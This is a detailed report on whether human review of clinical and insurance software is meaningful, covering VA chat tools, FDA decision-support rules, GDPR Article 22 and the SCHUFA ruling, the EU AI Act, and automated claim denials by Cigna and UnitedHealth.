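The inspectors found 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another, 79 of them clinical. Most of the clinical prompts were for drafting notes, and others were for summarizing a patient's care. VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools, and nobody tested the prompts centrally. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the result. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages,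 while a chat tool writes new text that may end up in a patient's record.

VA had treated a very similar product differently. Its Ambient AI Scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, and VA rates it as high-impact, with testing, monitoring and the other safeguards. A clinician is responsible for the final note in both cases. VA seems to have treated the tools differently because it acquired the scribe specifically for clinical notes, while staff found that use for the other tool themselves. A list of approved purposes can easily miss a general tool like this.

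To illustrate the risk, VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information. The researchers considered 44% of these errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. At that rate, nearly one in five 30-sentence notes would contain at least one serious error. The rate could be higher or lower with other prompts or newer models, and VA had not measured its own.

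A clinician who has talked to the patient can catch an invented symptom more easily than one who is summarizing years of records written by others. Omissions are harder to notice in either case. In the same study, the software left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and a clinician who reads only the draft has no sign that anything is missing.

VA was also unlikely to learn of mistakes afterwards. Its safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, but the inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. Errors involving AI could have gone unnoticed because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't identify which records AI had helped write. If a clinician signed a note in which AI had invented an allergy, an investigator could easily record the error as the clinician's alone.

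One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 encourages that but also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. For these tools, the lowest level was an individual clinician with general training and no tested prompts.

VA accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It plans to define acceptable clinical uses, assess the chat tools' performance before clinical use, monitor them and add AI to its safety reports, all by April 2027. The deadline for high-impact AI was a year earlier, but it never applied to these tools because VA had not classified them as high-impact.

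The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They state that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. Their claim is believable because they used standardized prompts and checked the output against the original material. Most of the clinicians they wrote about had no tested prompts and no required procedure for checking the output.

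### When clinical software is not a medical device

Companies that sell software to hospitals have a similar reason to emphasize the clinician's role. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, and may require evidence that a product is safe and effective before anyone can sell it. A 2016 law excludes clinical decision support from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions.

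The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines, and support or make recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

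The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. To meet the last condition, a company should explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches a recommendation, and what data the developers used to build and test it. The clinician also needs to see relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. The FDA considers that a clinician has too little time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. CHARTwatch would probably count as a device in the United States, because its alerts require a prompt response and don't explain why a patient is at risk.

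Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, so companies had a reason to offer a list of options. Under the revised guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Companies then don't need to pad the list with poor options, but the clinician's independent review becomes more important because the software shows no alternatives.

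Suppose a company sells two versions of a program that recommends antibiotics. The first shows only the name of a drug. The second uses the same model but also shows the patient's test results, the relevant guideline and an explanation of how the program works. The second version could avoid FDA review, even though it would make the same wrong recommendations as the first. The added information would help a careful doctor catch them, but a doctor with 20 patients waiting might never open it.

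The legal condition concerns what the company intends the doctor to be able to do, so the company doesn't have to show that doctors read the explanation or that they reject bad advice more often after reading it. It can therefore save the cost of an FDA application by designing the screen and writing the label for a clinician who checks everything. An explanation from a language model may also mislead, because the model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached the recommendation.

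Requiring FDA review of every program that quotes a guideline would be excessive and might discourage companies from explaining their products at all. A condition based on evidence would be more reliable. For example, a company could give doctors a set of cases, some with wrong recommendations, and measure how many of the errors they catch in the time they normally have.

If a VA hospital used the antibiotic program, the FDA might not review it because a doctor can check its advice, and VA might decide that it isn't high-impact because the same doctor's judgment is the basis for treatment. VA rates many clinical tools as high-impact, so it might rate this one that way too. But if the FDA didn't review the program and VA didn't rate it as high-impact, neither the FDA rules nor M-25-21 would require anyone to test it before doctors used it on patients.

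## European law: when human involvement counts

In the European Union, as in the United States, a decision can fall under lighter rules if a doctor reviews the program's advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions that software makes alone. The GDPR has applied to companies, public bodies and hospitals since 2018. Article 22 still applies if an employee approves whatever the software produces, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as a real review.

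### What Article 22 limits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a prohibition, so an organization can break the rule even if nobody objects.

An organization may still let software decide alone in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and contains suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organization relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Court expects the same protections in any law that authorizes automated decisions.

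Automated decisions based on health data also require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A contract with the patient would not by itself allow an insurer to let software refuse claims based on medical records.

If someone meaningfully reviews a case before the decision, the software has not decided alone and Article 22 does not apply. If the software has lawfully decided alone, the person affected has a right to human intervention afterwards, much like an appeal. Unlike Canada's final-decision rule, neither kind of human involvement depends on an impact score.

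A bank whose employees genuinely review every refusal does not owe applicants Article 22's safeguards, including the right to contest the decision. Banks therefore have an incentive to add human review, and if a token review counted, a bank could avoid the safeguards by paying someone to approve each refusal without examining it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

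The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to act on OQ's complaint. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The judges found the article's word "decision" broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score counts as the decision, even if a person signs the refusal.

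The judges also had a practical reason, which was that OQ would have had nobody to ask about the score if only the bank's refusal counted. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA could produce these credit scores only if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it accepted the finding about "almost all" refusals without examining how bank employees worked. A lender whose staff overrule one low score in five therefore can't tell from the judgment whether its scores count as decisions.

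### A clinical score that staff almost always follow

Suppose a hospital has too few places in a rehabilitation programme for stroke patients. It sends each patient's records to a company whose software estimates how much the patient would benefit. Doctors make the final decision, but they turn down 97% of patients who score below the company's cut-off.

Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the score could be the decision despite the doctor's signature. It is an automated evaluation of a patient's health, and losing the place could affect the patient at least as seriously as losing a loan. Because the score uses health data, the company would need each patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Patients could also ask the company for meaningful information about how the score works.

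The 97% figure is the weakest point in the analogy because it could mean either that the score is accurate or that the doctors have stopped checking it. The same doubt applies to Canadian officers who rarely override their software. A judge would need evidence of how the doctors worked, such as their opinions before they saw the score.

Who runs the software also matters. If the hospital had built the model, it would both make the decision and hold the information needed to explain it, so the gap that worried the judges would disappear. Article 22 would still apply if the doctors merely approved the scores, but there would be less reason to treat the score as a separate decision.

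The analogy is weaker again for scores that lead to extra attention. When CHARTwatch pages a resident, the patient gets closer monitoring and a doctor decides on the treatment. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has considered comparable software, which selects tax returns and benefit claims. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) advised the government that such selection can be lawful without specific legislation if it leads to a meaningful human assessment. This reasoning fits patients who trigger an alert, but not those the software wrongly rates as low-risk, because their score leads to no assessment. They would have to show that the missing alert affected them significantly even though their ordinary care continued.

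### Telling review from approval

Several authorities have described what a reviewer must do for the involvement to count. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and its final guidance that July. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that September. It offers practical advice but no legal interpretation. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), updated its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March 2026.

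The ICO expects a person to review every case before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. Spot checks are not enough, because some files are never checked. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either. By that standard, when the Canadian employment-insurance model closes files without an officer, those decisions are fully automated.

**Authority.** Reviewers need permission to disagree with the software, a practical way to do it and no reason to fear the consequences. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who sees that a performance warning concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system. Fear can also keep reviewers from making corrections. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers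 could change the result but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes.

The Polish case shows a risk in Canada's draft requirement to document every override. If officers have to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it, a record meant to show whether they use their own judgment could discourage them from using it. A department could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer agreed.

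**Competence.** The Dutch draft includes questions about whether reviewers could make the decision without the software, and whether they know what information it uses and how often it is wrong. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organization must train its staff not to accept results uncritically. In medicine, one person may not be able to master both the disease and the model, so the draft suggests that specialists in each could work as a team. A hospital could arrange this fairly easily when it chooses and tests a system, but a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to have a data scientist to call.

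Neither the Dutch draft nor the EDPS paper sets a minimum review time, since the time needed depends on the decision. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver broke the law. Daily quotas suggest that reviewers may not have enough time. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review because managers put volume ahead of accuracy.

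**Other information.** A reviewer who has only the software's data will find it hard to notice what that data leaves out. In one example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, software marks a warehouse worker as underperforming for arriving late, but a supervisor can see that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. In its draft, the regulator therefore asks whether reviewers have, or can get, information the software lacks, for example by contacting the person. Under the less demanding British draft, reviewers are expected to consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision, which a careful employee could do without learning anything new about the applicant.

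A doctor at the bedside meets the stricter Dutch standard almost automatically, because the patient can answer questions, but a doctor reviewing a file for an insurer may have only the records the software has already analysed.

**Actual overrides.** An organization can write a policy that meets all of these conditions and still have staff who approve everything. The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats override rates as a starting point for investigation. It suggests planting false data or wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice, giving reviewers some cases without the software's result, and mixing in randomly chosen people whom the software had not flagged.

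Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted them. A hospital could do the same with invented patients or old scans. Planting a wrong recommendation in a real patient's record would be much riskier, since a doctor who missed the error might act on it.

Reviewers with enough time and authority can still fail to protect the person affected. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The paper therefore includes the reviewer's intentions among its conditions for effective oversight.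 A regulator can't easily inspect intentions, but it can ask for a reviewer's targets and instructions.

None of these documents sets a threshold for sufficient human involvement. The Dutch authority calls its draft a tool, not a checklist. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version keeps the emphasis on authority, workload, timing and override rates. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version, leaves open when an output is a decision and when it affects someone significantly, the two questions that mattered most in the SCHUFA case. As a cautious default, the EDPS proposes that organizations presume a system is deciding alone if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

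### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR, including the general prohibition in Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*.

Under the new rules, an organization generally no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision alone. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) describes this as a move from tight restrictions to greater flexibility with safeguards. The Act also puts the regulators' test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful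 human involvement".

The stricter rule still applies to special-category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. According to the ICO, an organization may base an automated decision even partly on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorizes it. In the last two cases, the decision must also meet one of the conditions for substantial public interest.

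Suppose a British council uses software to calculate housing support from income and rent. The council may now be able to let the software decide alone, provided it offers the safeguards. If the software also uses information about an applicant's disability, the stricter rule applies. The council could avoid that rule by removing the medical information, but the decision might then not account for the reason an applicant needs a larger home.

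The reform changes less for hospitals, because nearly any clinical score uses health data. Software that allocated treatment without meaningful human involvement would still need either the patient's explicit consent or a basis in contract or law that also meets a public-interest condition. Consent is a weak protection in practice, because a patient who depends on the treatment may not feel free to refuse.

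The British guidance was still a draft in June 2026, after a consultation that closed on 29 May. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and Recruitment*, a final version was expected later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### Employers who thought they were deciding

The ICO has applied the test of meaningful involvement to hiring. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most said their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at its scores and chose which candidates advanced.

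The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager using it is trained to review every score and can read each candidate's answers, but studies only the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator considers that the software alone rejected the red candidates, even though a person clicked the button.

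The same process can therefore include a human decision for some candidates but not for those the software rated worst. By contrast, IRCC's visa software can approve eligibility, but officers handle all refusals.

Evidence from thirty employers can't show how common the problem is across Britain, and the ICO says only that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. But it also cites a survey of 1,000 recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The mistake is also easy to make honestly. A manager with 800 applications for one job will remember reading some of them carefully, and may not notice that all of those were green.

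Employers can now either have someone meaningfully review every candidate or accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards. The reform makes the second option lawful in many more cases, so employers have less to gain from pretending that a manager decides. A rejected candidate may be better off with an openly automated decision and a right to contest it than with a manager's cursory review.

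### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Under Article 14, a company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override a result, and stop the system. The company must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

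Article 14 does not generally require a person to make or approve the final decision. Oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so one specialist monitoring many cases could be enough for some systems. The exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

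Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people are able to oversee a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what they actually do. A hospital could satisfy the AI Act by buying software with a clear display and an override button and training its doctors well. It could still break the GDPR if the doctors then approved every result without reading it.

Medical software can be high-risk by two routes. The first covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a program that checks scans for tumours will usually be high-risk even though a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The second route is a list of sensitive uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, decisions by public authorities about eligibility for health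 care, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance.

A company can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. This resembles the American argument that software is not a principal basis for a decision, but the European argument is more limited, because a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A company could not make this argument for a program that scores emergency patients.

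The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the new dates.

| Route | Medical example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
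| Regulated products | Software that looks for tumours on scans | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not automatically count as one, as long as its failure poses no danger to health or safety. Most diagnostic software would gain little from this, since a missed tumour is a danger to health. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also reports guidance from the European Commission that a regulated product's realistic failures, and not only its stated purpose, can make its AI high-risk.

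Older systems may avoid the duties for longer. Cooley explains that a company can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. In 2029, a hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading program that was never designed to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter for public hospitals and benefit offices.

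## Health insurance denials: when a doctor must sign

In many US states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before denying it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### How an insurer decides what to pay for

Insurers generally pay only for medically necessary care, which roughly means care that the patient's condition calls for under accepted medical standards. An insurer may check this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or after treatment, when the bill arrives.

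Usually an employee enters the claim, a nurse screens it, and a company doctor called a medical director reviews it before any denial. Regulators told the news organization ProPublica that medical directors should examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise. A patient can appeal to the company and then, often, to an independent reviewer.

Private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older people, refused 12% of prior authorization requests in 2025, according to figures from the research group KFF in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. Plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces refused 18%. A refusal can be correct, since hospitals and doctors earn money from treatment and sometimes order care that does no good.

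### Refusals signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system is a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each one. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list, which doesn't require machine learning, and can approve payment if they match. If they don't, the claim goes into a batch for refusal, and a medical director signs the batch electronically.

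ProPublica investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum in 2023, and former employees told it that the directors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, or 1.2 seconds each. One director refused 121,000 claims in two months. At the five minutes per case that Nevada planned for its benefit rulings, those claims would have taken about five years of full-time work.

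Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these refusals. He had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna wrote that the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the blood test. The doctor who handled the appeal had cited van Terheyden's records and still reached a poor decision, so opening the file would not have been enough to ensure a good one.

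The cost of reviewing claims helps explain why Cigna's doctors didn't open files. Former executives said that a properly processed refusal can cost a few hundred dollars, so the company used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refused claim, which is less than a full review could have cost. Cigna also estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

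Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and, because the review happens after treatment, never denies anyone care. It also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). After the investigation, Cigna told ProPublica it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators.

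Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that manual reviews would add expense without making medicine more efficient. His argument is reasonable if the list is correct for every patient, but a blood test that is unnecessary for most people can be necessary for someone with bone pain, and a diagnosis code may not show the difference. Maryland's insurance regulator said that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which requires objective and flexible review.

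### What the time per case can show

A very short review time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, because a doctor can't open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, let alone check it against a policy. Review times are also easy to obtain, since the software records them. Cigna already sent its directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

An average can mislead, though. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim and approved 99 others in a single click would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. Some refusals also need only a few seconds of review, such as when the policy expired before the treatment.

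A long review time does not prove that a doctor reviewed the case. If a regulator required two minutes per case, an insurer could program the screen to stay open for two minutes while the doctor did something else. An insurer would find it harder to fake a combination of records showing whether the doctor opened the documents, how many cases the doctor handled that day, and how often the doctor disagreed with the software.

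### The Cigna lawsuits

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of it to continue in March 2025, but found that none of the six named plaintiffs had properly stated a claim for denied benefits. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment. Like the visa applicants who blamed Chinook, these patients needed evidence held by the other side, in this case Cigna.

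Two named plaintiffs remain after a third withdrew in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a later *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs have until 29 October to ask the judge to certify a class, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. They are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. On the proposed timetable, a ruling on whether the doctors' signatures satisfied the law is unlikely before 2027.

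### A predicted date for going home

A doctor can spend much longer than a second on a case and still defer to software. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin, went to a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Software called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case for the health news site STAT, in a series reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars.

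The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of 6 million. It then predicts the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date. Its maker, naviHealth, manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in that market, bought naviHealth in 2020.

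STAT reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target applied overall, so a manager could in principle offset one patient's long stay with another's short one. *Denied by AI*, from the Online Journalism Awards, adds that employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

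UnitedHealth denies that the model decides anything. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly health workers such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who examine each patient's clinical information and apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News, in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

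Walter's records seem inconsistent with that account. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified. Her case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth and involved a different insurer, so it doesn't show what UnitedHealth's doctors do now.

Even on the company's own account, nH Predict can influence a refusal. Coordinators use it to help set when they review whether a patient should stay, so it may affect when someone first asks whether to stop paying, even if the doctor who answers never sees the prediction. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target would also have a reason to refer a patient sooner. The doctor would then be making the final decision about a case that the software had helped to select.

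### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients would have had a weaker claim if the insurer had promised less.

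In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much more evidence, including documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. Pay and performance targets may be more revealing, because they would show whether employees were free to disagree with the prediction.

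The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth to manage that care, along with the nH Predict software. The company made both changes together, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to the model. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes posts that revived a claim of a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that number on refusals that patients successfully appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the number is weak evidence about the other refusals.

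On 1 September 2026, a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The defence matters because the patients want part of their premiums back. They argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for a plan whose promised reviews they did not receive. On 4 September, UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

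### What California requires

California responded with *SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, said through his office that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. It applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by using a simple list like PxDx.

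Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The reviewer can still be an employee of the insurer. California already allowed only these professionals to deny coverage on medical grounds, so the law mainly adds requirements for the software and the review.

The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A director who signs refusals in batches without opening the files would clearly violate this rule. The software must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and may not base its result solely on group data. An insurer could argue that nH Predict complies because it starts with the patient's age, diagnosis and abilities, then looks for similar people.

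Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The ban on delay is useful because a program could otherwise keep requesting documents until the patient gives up, without ever issuing a denial. Modifying care includes cutting a request for 30 days of nursing care to 14.

Software may still sort requests, look for missing documents, summarize a file and compare it with a guideline. On the usual reading, insurers may also use it to approve care. The law reserves decisions on medical necessity for professionals, which could include approvals, but its explicit ban covers only denying, delaying or modifying care. The law does not clearly forbid software from advising a doctor to deny a request.

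The law also requires insurers to apply the software fairly, review its performance periodically and let regulators inspect it. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime, and regulators can impose administrative penalties, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1120* analysis. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and insurers don't have to publish how often their doctors reject the software's result. It also generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs both.

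### Arizona, Texas and the federal government

Arizona passed a shorter law, HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law doesn't mention AI, so it bars the doctor from simply copying a nurse's conclusion as well as a program's, which makes sense if the aim is for the doctor to think about the case.

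Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, goes further on paper. It prohibits companies that review care from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect their systems at any time. On a strict reading, a doctor could not base a refusal even partly on a program's recommendation. But the law allows software for administrative support, and an insurer could describe a program that summarizes medical records that way, even if the summary left out a fact that would have persuaded the doctor to approve the care.

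The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Arizona's law could be the hardest of the three to challenge as an AI law, since it regulates the medical director and doesn't mention AI.

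### Medicare pays contractors to find unnecessary care

The federal government is testing software for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) plans to run the test, called WISeR, for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, CMS argues that earlier prior authorization programs significantly reduced its spending on the services they covered.

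A private contractor in each state uses software to screen prior authorization requests. The software can support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. A provider who skips this step faces a review before Medicare pays.

The clinician who must make the final decision works for a contractor that earns money from refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, the fee for a qualifying refusal depends on Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. If the average were $10,000 and the contractor's share were 10% (both invented figures), a refusal that stands would earn the contractor $1,000, and an approval would earn it nothing.

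CMS has tried to counter this incentive. According to the National Law Review, a contractor isn't paid if the provider resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, CMS takes the money back after a successful appeal, and it adjusts payments each year for quality. These protections are sensible, but the first two depend on somebody contesting the refusal. If as few people contested refusals as Cigna expected for PxDx, contractors would keep the fees for most of their mistakes.

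The pilot started on 15 January 2026, two weeks late because of technical problems. In early figures from Texas, reported by The Washington Post and repeated in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed initially, or 58%. This is very different from signing in batches and suggests that the physicians examined at least some cases. Many patients therefore waited for a physician to approve care that qualified, although some requests may have succeeded only because the provider sent more documents.

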